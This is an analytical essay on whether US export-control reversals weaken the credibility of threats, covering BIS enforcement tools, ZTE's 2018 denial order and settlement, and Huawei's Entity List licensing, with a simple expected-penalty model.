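# Export-control reversals and the credibility of US threats, from ZTE to Nvidia

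## Export controls as threats, and what makes a threat believed

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for most commercial technology with possible military uses, and decides who gets a licence to export it. The rules cover advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, the software for designing them, and some products made abroad with American technology. Losing access to this technology can put the whole business at risk for a firm that builds phones or trains AI models.

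An export control can keep an item out of someone's hands, or it can serve as a threat, for example that a company will lose its American parts unless it stops selling to Iran. Since 2018 the United States has several times cut off a technology firm, or said it would, and then relented. It lifted a ban on the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE within months, licensed sales to Huawei after restricting it in 2019, and in 2025 and 2026 cleared the American chip designer Nvidia to sell China chips that the government had earlier restricted. A reversal here means that the government lifts or suspends a restriction it has announced or imposed, or grants licenses for the sales it restricted. People who study these cases disagree about whether reversals make the next threat harder to believe. The answer depends partly on legal detail, because some of BIS's tools are much easier to take back than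 others.

### What BIS can do to a firm

The harshest tool is the denial order. Under the standard terms in BIS's *Part 764*, the named firm may not take part in any transaction involving an item exported from the United States that is subject to BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations. Nobody else may supply the firm with such items, help it buy them or service the ones it already has. The ban applies however ordinary the item is. When BIS activated an order against ZTE in April 2018, the company lost access even to off-the-shelf components, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). BIS publishes every denial order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, including how long the order lasts and whether any part is suspended.

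How quickly BIS can impose a denial order depends on the procedure. In a contested case, an administrative law judge hears the charges and recommends a sanction, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS then has 30 days to affirm, change or throw out the recommendation. BIS's procedural rules allow about a year for the whole process. A settlement is quicker because the Assistant Secretary can sign one before BIS serves formal charges. The Assistant Secretary can also suspend the denial while the firm is on probation. If the firm then breaks the terms, the official who signed the settlement can revive the order and decide how much chance the firm gets to respond. A temporary denial order requires no hearing. According to *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the Assistant Secretary can issue one for up to 180 days to prevent an "imminent" violation,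 and can renew it. An appeal does not suspend the order.

A few officials can undo a denial order. BIS can replace the order with a new settlement, as it did for ZTE, and its licensing staff can authorise particular dealings with a denied firm on written request.

The Entity List involves more of the government. It is a public list of foreign parties to whom exporters need a licence to send the items named in each party's entry. BIS's listing rule requires only a reasonable belief that a party poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, not proof of a violation. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate, makes the decision. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. It normally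 votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal.

A listing is formally hard to bargain away because any one department can block a removal, but there are two ways around the block. First, an agency that loses the vote can take the matter through two more senior boards to the President. The unanimity rule does not apply above the committee, so a President who wants a firm off the list has a way to remove it. Second, the government can keep the firm on the list but license sales to it, as it did with Huawei. The firm itself can ask for removal, but it cannot appeal a refusal through BIS's ordinary appeals process.

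An is-informed letter involves the least procedure. BIS writes to one company and tells it that a certain item, customer or destination now requires a licence. In guidance for exporters, BIS (2024) explained that a letter binds only the company that receives it, whereas a public listing binds anyone who deals in items subject to the rules. Each letter also sets its own standard for judging licence applications. One of the regulations that authorise such letters, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires that the notice come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or at that official's direction. The notice can be oral if a written version follows within two working days, so a phone call can be enough to halt a line of sales.

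When BIS imposes a licence requirement by letter, the public may not hear of it. BIS also keeps information about licence applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary approves its release. The regulation sets out no procedure for withdrawing a letter, so the officials who sent it can presumably withdraw it just as quietly, or leave it in place and approve the licences.

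The licence review policy is the standard BIS applies once an exporter needs a licence. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant should expect a refusal unless it can show good reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, it should expect a licence unless there is good reason to refuse. Case-by-case review presumes neither outcome. BIS can reverse a control in practice by changing this standard, without repealing anything. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, effective on the day of publication. Exporters still needed a licence for Nvidia's H200, but they now had a realistic chance of getting one.

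The applicant's gain is not secure either. Every licence remains open to revision, suspension or revocation, under eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*.

### Controls on hold

BIS can also suspend a rule it has already published. Its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended its restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by firms on the Entity List and certain other lists (Federal Register, 2025). The rule closed a gap that let listed firms buy through subsidiaries. Six weeks later, on 10 November, BIS suspended it for a year, and then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The Under Secretary signed the extension without inviting public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of BIS's main powers, exempts such rules from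 the usual requirement to do so.

BIS gave no reason for the extra two months. On 9 November 2026, the day the extension took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ministry described this step as carrying out the consensus of the eighth round of trade talks with the United States. The matching dates strongly suggest an exchange, though BIS did not mention one in its notice.

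This is negotiable enforcement, meaning that a later deal with the target, its suppliers or its government can change the penalty or the restriction. The term is not a criticism in itself, since plea bargains and regulatory settlements are negotiable too. The Affiliates Rule is a clearer case than most because the firms it covered did nothing to earn its suspension, and their government appears to have obtained it for them.

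The official who signs an export control may not be the one who decides on it. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which closes the loophole of renting computing power in third countries. The press release from BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, recorded that the rule went from filing to full force in three days. If other parts of the government can direct BIS to impose a control that quickly, a foreign firm or its government may well conclude that it should also approach them about lifting one.

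### Who has to believe the threat

A single restriction reaches at least three audiences, and each cares about something different.

The foreign target wants to know whether the restriction will come and whether it will last. The American supplier carries much of the legal duty, though it has usually done nothing wrong. An is-informed letter is addressed to the supplier, not the foreign customer, and a wilful violation of the rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Suppliers therefore have strong reasons to obey while a restriction stands, but they also lose sales, which gives them every reason to lobby for its end. A control can thus be entirely believable to the company that has to stop shipping and much less so to the customer, who knows that the supplier is lobbying Washington to lift it.

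The remaining audience is the onlookers: other Chinese firms that might be targeted next, investors, and allied governments deciding whether to adopt similar controls. The choice of tool affects how much they can learn. Anyone can read a published denial order, including its stated term, and see its later replacement, but a private letter followed by confidential licences leaves very little public record unless the company discloses them.

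Reputation is what these observers infer about a government's future conduct from how it treated earlier targets. They often struggle to tell whether a government backed down, because they have to guess what a control was for. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) argued that American chip policy had never settled whether it aimed to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which China develops. The H200 decision looks like a retreat if the aim was to cap China's capability, but it could look like the policy working as intended if the aim was to keep Chinese firms buying American chips. Tang and Tran doubted that it would achieve even that, since Beijing was still pushing its firms towards domestic suppliers.

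### Threat and assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, and compellence is a threat meant to make someone act or stop acting. Either works only if the target believes it. A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks the government is to impose the threatened restriction and keep it in place.

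For a threat to work, the target must believe both the threat and the assurance, which is the stated or implied promise that complying will prevent or end the punishment. A firm that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to comply. In *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal*, a study of American sanctions, Rosenberg and Tama (2019) treated these beliefs as separate kinds of credibility and argued that sanctions need both.

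Rosenberg and Tama's 2019 diagnosis is a useful corrective to critics of the ZTE and Nvidia decisions, who complain that relief comes too easily. They thought the bigger problem was that the United States failed to deliver relief it had promised. Their main examples were Iran and Cuba, where the first Trump administration reimposed sanctions that the Obama administration had lifted after long negotiations. They argued that this made other governments trust American assurances less too, and made allies warier of joining future pressure campaigns. They also pointed to a fall in the number of people and entities that the Treasury took off its sanctions lists, from 388 in 2017 to 52 in 2018, though they called such counts an imperfect measure, and a drop over one year could have several causes. The Iran case is stronger evidence, because a government negotiated, made concessions and got relief,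 then lost it.

Assurance also depends on whether the person making the promise can deliver. Rosenberg and Tama observed that the Obama administration could not offer Iran or Cuba complete relief, because Congress would not repeal the underlying laws, and so it got smaller concessions. BIS tools also differ in how much relief officials can promise. The officials who impose a denial order can replace it with a settlement, which gives their offer of relief some credibility. Commerce cannot promise removal from the Entity List on its own authority, because four other departments may have a vote, and features like this make relief hard to promise as well as making the restriction hard to abandon.

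### What a threatened firm expects to lose

A little arithmetic shows how threat and relief combine. Suppose a firm is considering a forbidden sale that would bring it a gain, G. It believes that the government will impose a restriction in response with probability p, and that the government will then reverse the restriction with probability q. If the restriction stays, the firm loses L. If the government reverses it, the firm loses only F, the cost of obtaining relief, which covers any fine or fee and the sales lost in the meantime. The expected penalty is

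p[(1 − q)L + qF]

and the firm is deterred if this exceeds G.

Suppose p = 0.5, L = 10 and G = 2, with L and G in, say, billions of dollars. If reversals never happen (q = 0), the expected penalty is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the gain, so the firm holds back. If the firm thinks a reversal is 80 percent likely and relief would cost only 1.5 (F = 1.5), the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.6, and the sale is worth the risk. If relief costs 6 instead, the expected penalty is 0.5 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6) = 3.4, which deters the firm even though it still thinks a reversal is 80 percent likely.

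The cost of relief matters as well as its likelihood. At these values, with a reversal 80 percent likely, the threat works only if relief costs more than 2.5. If relief costs more than 4, the threat works even on a firm that is certain of a reversal. If it costs as much as the restriction itself, the probability of reversal makes no difference. Counting reversals is therefore a poor way to judge whether threats still work. To get relief, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and had to replace its board and senior executives. It had also lost business while the order was in force. A firm whose government gets a rule suspended in trade talks may pay nothing for relief.

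F is the cost to the target, but part of the price of a reversal may fall on others. For example, the United States attached a 25 percent tariff to the H200 chips it allowed into China. Any part of that tariff that Nvidia absorbs does nothing to discourage the Chinese buyer.

The formula assumes that a firm that complies will not be punished. Suppose a compliant firm still sees a 30 percent chance of a permanent cut-off, perhaps because its government is in a quarrel with Washington. It then expects to lose 3 by complying. If it expects no reversals, it also expects a net loss of 3 from defiance, since it would lose 5 on average and gain 2. The firm has no reason left to comply, although the threat is as believable as before, because it lacks the assurance that compliance will protect it.

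The numbers in any real case are guesses, because both probabilities are the target's beliefs and outsiders see only what the firm does. The loss L also changes over time, since a firm that fears a cut-off can hedge by spending money on stockpiles, substitute suppliers or other markets. If hedging reduces L from 10 to 3, the expected penalty with no chance of reversal is 1.5, and the firm goes ahead with the sale even if it believes the threat. Defiance alone cannot show that a government has lost its credibility, because a target that has stopped believing its threats behaves in much the same way as one that has stopped needing American parts.

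## ZTE: a cut-off imposed and lifted in 2018

ZTE is a Shenzhen company that makes phones and telecoms network equipment. In April 2018, when ZTE was China's second-largest telecoms producer, BIS banned it from buying American technology for seven years, but lifted the ban after 89 days. BIS published its main orders in the case, so outsiders can see what it threatened, why it acted and what ZTE paid to have the ban lifted.

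### Iran, North Korea and the 2017 settlement

In December 2010 ZTE signed contracts for two telecoms projects in Iran, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The networks needed American components, which ZTE could not legally send to Iran without a US licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's March 2017 press release, *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, describes what followed. Senior managers planned to use "isolation companies", separate firms that would supply the American parts and keep ZTE's name off the transactions. But at first ZTE shipped the parts itself, packing them among its own equipment and leaving them off the customs forms. Later it had another company collect and ship them. By January 2016 it had sent Iran about $32 million worth of American goods. It also illegally shipped telecoms equipment to North Korea.

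ZTE paused its shipments to Iran after Reuters reported on its Iranian business in March 2012, but resumed them while the US investigation was still running. It told its outside lawyers that the shipments had stopped, and they unknowingly passed the lie on to investigators. A team of about 13 employees removed the later Iranian sales from ZTE's databases to hide them from forensic accountants. According to the order BIS published in the Federal Register (2018), each member had to sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000.

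The Commerce Department cut off ZTE's supply of American components in March 2016, which prompted the company to come forward and negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. ZTE began to correct its false statements the next month.

In the March 2017 settlement, ZTE admitted 380 export violations to BIS and agreed to plead guilty in federal court. It paid $892 million, of which $430 million was for the criminal case, $361 million went to BIS and about $101 million went to the Treasury. BIS suspended a further $300 million fine and a seven-year denial order, but could activate both if ZTE broke the settlement's terms within seven years. The terms included answering BIS's questions truthfully.

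### The letters about 39 employees

In November 2016, while BIS was still investigating, ZTE's lawyers wrote to the US government about how the company was disciplining the staff involved. In July 2017, when ZTE was on probation, they wrote again to confirm that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. The two letters covered 39 people in total. ZTE had promised to issue letters of reprimand and cut 2016 bonuses by 30 to 50 percent.

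In February 2018 BIS asked for a status report on everyone named, including their pay and bonuses. ZTE had not sent the reprimands, and did so only about a month after BIS asked. All but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonus. ZTE admitted the false statements in a phone call on 6 March. A week later BIS notified ZTE that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties, and ZTE replied within three days.

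In its reply, ZTE asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid reprimanding some employees and docking their bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait until an internal investigation could answer that question. BIS refused, writing that ZTE's reasons were irrelevant because the company had admitted the false statements and had acted unwisely throughout the investigation.

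ZTE's question bears on whether such threats work. Suppose the lie saved ZTE $1 million and the ban would cost it $1 billion. Any chance of punishment above one in a thousand should then have been enough to deter the company from lying. Most likely, the people behind the letters did not expect BIS to check, or were not thinking about the company's survival when they approved them. In either case, a harsher penalty would have made little difference. ZTE may also have assumed that it could settle a second cut-off as it had settled the one in 2016, but nothing in its published exchange with BIS shows this.

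### The order of 15 April 2018

Richard Majauskas, the acting Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, had signed the order approving the 2017 settlement. On 15 April 2018 he activated the denial order in full, effective immediately and lasting until 13 March 2025. He could have collected the suspended $300 million instead, or imposed a shorter ban. He reasoned that since $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, a further fine of about a third of that was unlikely to reform it. The order described ZTE as "incapable of being, or unwilling to be, a reliable and trustworthy recipient" of American goods.

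Denial orders apply to a buyer, whatever the product, so this one covered even everyday chips and software that most other Chinese firms could buy without a licence. American companies supplied 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's components, worth about $2.6 billion a year, according to Reuters' *China’s ZTE Will Pay Almost $900 Million in U.S. Sanctions Case* (2017). That share understates ZTE's dependence on them, because a phone designed around a Qualcomm processor cannot ship without one.

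ZTE (2018) protested on 20 April that it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and had given its US-appointed monitor more than 132,000 pages of documents. In early May, less than four weeks after the order, the company announced that it had halted its major operations, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

The ban also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Wiley Rein noted its effects on network operators around the world and on owners of ZTE phones. BIS later issued temporary licences so that suppliers could support existing networks and handsets, as the trade journal WorldECR reported in *US Department of Commerce terminates denial order for ZTE* (2018).

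### How the ban came off

On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business quickly. He wrote that too many jobs in China had been lost and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. The next day he added that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and he linked the matter to the larger trade deal he was negotiating with China and to his relationship with Xi.

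Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced a new settlement on 7 June, 25 days after the first of these posts. The reasons he gave were about enforcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), presented the deal as a way to change ZTE's behaviour and set a precedent for monitoring. Ross said that the suspended ban, the money in escrow and the compliance team would together protect national security. The release mentions neither the trade talks nor Chinese jobs.

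The new terms went well beyond those of 2017:

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $892 million to three agencies | A further $1 billion to Commerce |
| Money at risk after a breach | $300 million, still in ZTE's hands | $400 million, in escrow at a US bank |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Oversight | Independent monitor for three years; six audit reports | BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years; nine audit reports |
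| Staff | Dismissal of four senior employees and discipline for others | New board, and replacement of all leaders at or above senior vice president |

According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra (2018), ZTE also had to publish the export classification of everything it sold and could not rehire the executives it removed. The compliance team would work inside the company but answer to BIS.

BIS kept the ban in force until ZTE had paid the $1 billion and placed the $400 million in escrow. On 13 July, Majauskas, who had approved the original settlement and imposed the ban, lifted it by signing BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

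### What relief cost ZTE

Press and law-firm accounts often put ZTE's total penalty at $2.29 billion, adding the $892 million from 2017 to the $1.4 billion from 2018. That overstates what ZTE had lost by then, because $400 million of the 2018 penalty was held in escrow and goes back to the company after ten years if it commits no violations, as The Express Tribune reported. Without the escrow, the total is about $1.89 billion. The new $1 billion alone was more than all three agencies had collected in 2017, and over three times the suspended fine that BIS could have imposed.

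The sum was painful but affordable for ZTE. The fine equaled roughly 6 percent of the company's 2017 revenue of 108.8 billion yuan (about $16 billion), or just under 9 percent with the escrow. The fine was also well above ZTE's 2017 profit of 4.6 billion yuan (about $0.7 billion).

The fine was only part of the damage. In 2018 ZTE recorded a net loss of about 7 billion yuan, roughly $1 billion, and its revenue fell to 85.5 billion yuan. Its net result was 11.6 billion yuan worse than the year before, and the fine accounts for a little over half of that. The other 5 billion yuan, about $750 million, is a crude estimate of what three months without American parts cost the company, since other things also affected its results that year. On this estimate, F, the cost of obtaining relief, was about $1.75 billion, which a firm that studied ZTE's accounts would not have considered cheap.

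### Political retreat or hard bargain?

Many observers thought the US had withdrawn its threat for political reasons. The International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Trump Reverses ZTE Penalties in Exchange for Trade Concessions* (2018) makes this claim in its title, and the Senate was by then considering an amendment to restore the ban. The timing supports this view, since Trump said he wanted ZTE back in business before Commerce had announced any terms. The reasons he gave were also unrelated to whether ZTE was now telling the truth. But BIS's published orders mention no Chinese concession, so the evidence for a direct exchange comes from Trump's own remarks and the trade talks under way at the time.

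Commerce took the opposite view and, with some justification, called the settlement the harshest ever imposed in such a case. The June terms also addressed Majauskas's April objection that another fine would not make ZTE honest. They removed the leadership under which ZTE had lied and put people who answered to BIS inside the company. A seven-year ban would have done neither, and by ZTE's own account it would have destroyed the company, leaving BIS with nothing to supervise.

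The two readings are compatible, since the cut-off explains why ZTE accepted such terms, while politics better explains why relief came so soon. The suspended order had not kept ZTE honest in 2017, but an actual loss of supplies made it negotiate in 2016 and again in 2018. Trump probably weakened Commerce's bargaining position by announcing the outcome he wanted in advance. ZTE still paid $1 billion and gave up its whole board, which suggests how badly it needed American parts.

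Without the President's intervention, Commerce might have reached a similar settlement later, or held out for more. The case does show that a President could order a way out of a seven-year ban within a month of its start, after discussions with China's head of state. That gave other Chinese firms a reason to expect that Beijing could help them, even if they also expected to pay heavily.

### ZTE since 2018

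By July 2018 ZTE was free of US export restrictions, apart from an Iranian affiliate that stayed on the Entity List. ZTE was still on probation with both the federal court and BIS. The court's probation was meant to last three years but lasted five, ending in March 2022. By then, prosecutors had accused a ZTE researcher and a Georgia Tech professor of abusing the visa system to bring Chinese nationals to the United States to work for ZTE. The judge chose not to punish the company over this but encouraged the government to pursue the matter, according to TechYes, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

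ZTE's probation with BIS runs until June 2028, and the company evidently takes it seriously. ZTE warned employees in a management statement on export compliance, *2024-2025年度中兴通讯关于出口管制合规的管理层承诺声明*, that a violation could bring back the denial order. The warning is weak evidence of good conduct, but it shows that ZTE still used the threat to manage its staff six years after the ban.

ZTE's record with another US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), is less reassuring. The FCC requires ZTE to list the affiliates that make equipment covered by US security restrictions. ZTE named one in 2023. When the FCC inquired in 2025, ZTE disclosed 15 more, and FCC staff concluded that it should have listed 11 of them. In August 2026 the FCC proposed a penalty of $188,491 against ZTE and another Chinese firm, Hytera, in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026).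 The sum is trivial and the case is not about exports, but incomplete disclosure to a US agency is similar to the conduct that led to the 2018 ban.

A bribery investigation is far more serious. Freifeld and Lynch (2025), in *Exclusive-China’s ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had paid bribes to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. Their sources expected a settlement of more than $1 billion, and one thought it could reach $2 billion or more. Commerce was reviewing the same facts to decide whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. The latest bribery-related act investigators had found was in 2018, so it may matter a good deal whether it came before or after the agreement that June.

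If Commerce finds a breach, it can take the $400 million in escrow and activate a ten-year ban. ZTE still buys from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. Its Hong Kong shares fell about 13 percent on the news, though Bamboo Works noted that they were still more than double their 2018 low. ZTE is less able to absorb a large fine than it was at the time of the report. It earned $1.16 billion in 2024, but its profit for the first half of 2026 fell 46 percent from a year earlier to 2.75 billion yuan (about $406 million).

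The Chinese government would have to approve any settlement, according to the Reuters sources, so it would again have a say in how a US case against ZTE ends. ZTE reported in its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026), published on 21 August, that it was still communicating with the US side about the investigation.

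## Huawei: a restriction that stayed but was licensed

BIS put Huawei, a Shenzhen company like ZTE and then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019, ten months after ZTE got its American suppliers back. Huawei is still on the list, but the amount its suppliers could sell to it has varied a great deal because the government kept changing what it would license.

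### The listing of May 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List with effect from 16 May 2019 (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019, 84 Fed. Reg. 22961). It cited reasonable cause to believe that Huawei had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. It gave the example of a 13-count federal indictment accusing Huawei of illegally supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services and of deceiving the US government about it. Huawei pleaded not guilty. In its announcement, the Department of Commerce (2019) gave the broader purpose of keeping foreign-owned companies from using American technology in ways that might harm national security.

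Huawei faced charges that no court had ruled on, whereas ZTE had admitted its violations before BIS cut it off. Huawei's restriction was also milder on paper, because its suppliers could apply for licences, while ZTE's denial order banned all dealings in American items. However, BIS said it would presume denial for every item Huawei's suppliers applied to sell.

In another respect, Huawei's position was worse than ZTE's. ZTE could have avoided its ban by keeping the terms of its settlement, and the ban had an end date. Huawei's listing was indefinite, and the rule named nothing Huawei could do to get off the list, so Huawei had no assurance from BIS that changing its conduct would end the punishment.

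### The President's offer

A week after the listing, President Trump called Huawei "very dangerous" but said he could imagine a trade deal with China that included it in some form, The Japan Times (2019) reported. On 29 June, after meeting Xi Jinping in Osaka, he said American companies could sell Huawei equipment that raised no national security issue. China's G20 envoy welcomed the statement on the condition that the United States kept its word, according to Caixin's *Trump Says America to Resume Sales to Huawei* (2019).

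Trump also wanted to leave the Huawei question until the end of the trade talks. Converge Digest's *Trump allows U.S. tech shipments to Huawei* (2019) reports his remarks and a reply from Senator Marco Rubio, who said that a reversal would destroy the credibility of American warnings about the company. Rubio's concern differs from the usual one about threats because it involves whether allies believe a warning. Washington was asking them to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks because it was dangerous, and they could reasonably doubt the danger when the President was willing to bargain over it.

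Huawei's entry on the list did not change after Osaka. In March 2020 BIS still told exporters, in the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020), that it would review applications under a presumption of denial. Issuing licences was easier than changing the entry, which would have required a unanimous committee vote or a decision at a higher level. The Taipei Times (2024), carrying a Reuters report, attributed licences worth billions of dollars to a Trump administration policy that let Huawei buy far more than a listed company usually can. Trump therefore partly kept his Osaka promise, but through decisions on individual applications that the public could not see.

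### Five extensions

Another signal was the temporary general licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2019) issued for Huawei within days of the listing. It let anyone carry out certain transactions without applying for a licence. These covered the upkeep of existing networks and phones, and research into security flaws. BIS first set the licence to expire after 90 days, on 19 August 2019, then moved the date to 18 November, 16 February 2020, 1 April, 15 May and finally 13 August 2020, so it lasted almost 15 months.

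The licence mostly helped Huawei's customers, so its five extensions are weaker evidence of wavering than they appear. One trade group estimated that up to a quarter of rural American phone carriers had Huawei equipment in their networks. When BIS asked for comments in March 2020, all 13 companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep the licence, and many wanted it made permanent or extended for three to 18 months. BIS let it lapse that August and kept only the part on security research. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the rule that ended the licence, states that its purpose had always been to give firms time to find other suppliers.

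The repeated extensions may still have done some harm. After four extensions and nearly a year to prepare, firms were asking for more time. Some carriers could not have replaced their equipment that fast, but others had little reason to hurry when BIS kept postponing the deadline. BIS conceded that short extensions unnecessarily burdened industry and government.

### Chips made abroad

While BIS was extending this permission, it was preparing a much harsher restriction. The 2019 listing had a large gap because Huawei designed many of its own chips and had them made abroad, chiefly by TSMC in Taiwan. Such a chip might contain nothing American and so fall outside BIS's rules, even though the factory relied on American machines and software.

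In May 2020 BIS claimed authority over these chips through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology. Under the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a foreign factory that used American equipment essential to production needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs and deliver them to Huawei. Factories could still ship chips before 14 September if they had begun making them before 15 May.

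This version applied only to Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy chips that other foreign companies had designed. BIS closed that gap on 17 August by extending the rule to any foreign-made item produced with the specified American technology, whoever designed it, if the item was going into a Huawei product or Huawei was a party to the sale. BIS also listed another 38 affiliates, bringing the total to 152, and rejected a request to extend the September deadline to November.

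As a concession, the August rule also let BIS review license applications case by case for foreign-made items that could support only 4G or older networks and devices. Applications for anything capable of 5G still faced a presumption of denial. The rule thus gave BIS control over far more of Huawei's supplies and more freedom to let some of them through, so Huawei's access to chips now depended heavily on officials' licensing decisions.

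### What the government licensed

The clearest figures on Huawei alone cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. In that period, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61.4 billion, returned 48 applications without a decision and denied two, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's summary, *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. BIS gave the figures to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which published them.

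For longer periods, BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) gives official totals for all the Chinese companies on the list combined.

| Applications decided | Approved | Denied, revoked or returned |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, November 2020 to April 2021 | 113, worth $61.4 billion | 50, worth $29.8 billion |
| All listed Chinese firms, 2021 | $222 billion | $337 billion |
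| All listed Chinese firms, 2018 to 2023 | 2,641, worth $335 billion | 1,293, worth $545 billion |

The licensing figures support both critics and defenders of BIS. Over the six years, BIS approved two-thirds of the applications, but these made up only 38 percent of the total value. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), its chairman, Michael McCaul, complained that BIS had denied only 8 percent of licences for listed Chinese firms in early 2022. That figure excludes applications that BIS returned, some of which the applicants had probably withdrawn because they expected a refusal.

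The dollar values also greatly overstate trade. A licence normally lasts four years, and its value is the supplier's estimate of what it might sell in that time, which need not be backed by orders. According to Reuters' *Trump admin slams China's Huawei, halting shipments from Intel, others*, applications worth about $400 billion were waiting for a decision in January 2021. Spread over four years, that is $100 billion a year, but Huawei spent about $70 billion on components in 2018, of which some $11 billion went to American firms. The $61.4 billion that BIS approved comes to about $15 billion a year at most, and it includes foreign-made goods that had needed no licence before 2020. Some of the items were never going to Huawei, since a supplier needs a licence even when a listed company is only an intermediary.

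BIS has played down what it approved. In 2024 it gave exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors for tablets as examples. But Foley Hoag reported that BIS had also noted that semiconductors made up nearly half of the approved items in the least restricted categories. These chips may well have been harmless, or available from other countries, but they mattered more to Huawei's business than office furniture did.

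The bureau also disputed that it was ignoring its own standard. BIS wrote in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that "the Entity List is not a blacklist" and that earlier administrations had set policies for some well-known companies that were "not simply presumptions of denial". That is accurate for the older foreign-made technology covered by the August 2020 rule, but harder to reconcile with the rule's statement that all other applications would face a presumption of denial.

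### Licences taken back

In January 2021, days before Trump left office, the government quietly told suppliers that it was revoking some of these licences and intended to reject dozens of applications. One Reuters source said it had revoked eight licences held by four companies. Intel and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia were among the suppliers affected. Senior officials from four departments had met about six times that month to settle which products could support 5G. They then decided to deny most of roughly 150 disputed applications, which together were worth $120 billion.

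Few of those denials appear in the committee's figures. Suppliers had 20 days to respond to a notice and Commerce had 45 days to reconsider, so most should have been final by late March. Yet BIS recorded only two denials by 20 April, and the applications it returned were worth just $30 billion. The totals for all of 2021 suggest that many refusals came later in the year. Even so, a supplier that read about the crackdown in January would have had a poor idea of what BIS was approving that winter.

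Congress had trouble following the policy too. In January 2023 Reuters reported that Commerce had stopped granting licences for Huawei. McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS, called this a positive step in the committee's *McCaul on Commerce Decision to Halt U.S. Critical Tech to CCP-Beholden Huawei*. But in March he had to ask BIS whether the report was true, how many licences remained in force and what they were worth (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). The head of BIS had told the committee a week earlier that the policy was "under assessment". If McCaul could not tell whether sales to Huawei had stopped, foreign firms had little chance of working it out.

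In 2024 the Biden administration revoked eight more licences, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm. Commerce confirmed in May that it had revoked "certain" licences, and a document prepared for McCaul gave the number in July. That month a House committee wanted BIS to cancel every licence for Huawei and SMIC, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Summer Update* (2024). BIS did not accuse Huawei of any new violation when it revoked the licences; the change was that Huawei was recovering.

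### How Huawei adjusted

Huawei hedged early by increasing its inventories 73 percent in 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion). Its revenue still rose after the listing, from 721 billion yuan in 2018 to 891 billion in 2020. It fell after the foreign-made chip rules, dropping 29 percent in 2021 to 637 billion yuan, and sales at the consumer business, which includes phones, halved. Part of the drop reflects the sale of Honor, Huawei's budget phone brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because the restrictions had cut off its supplies.

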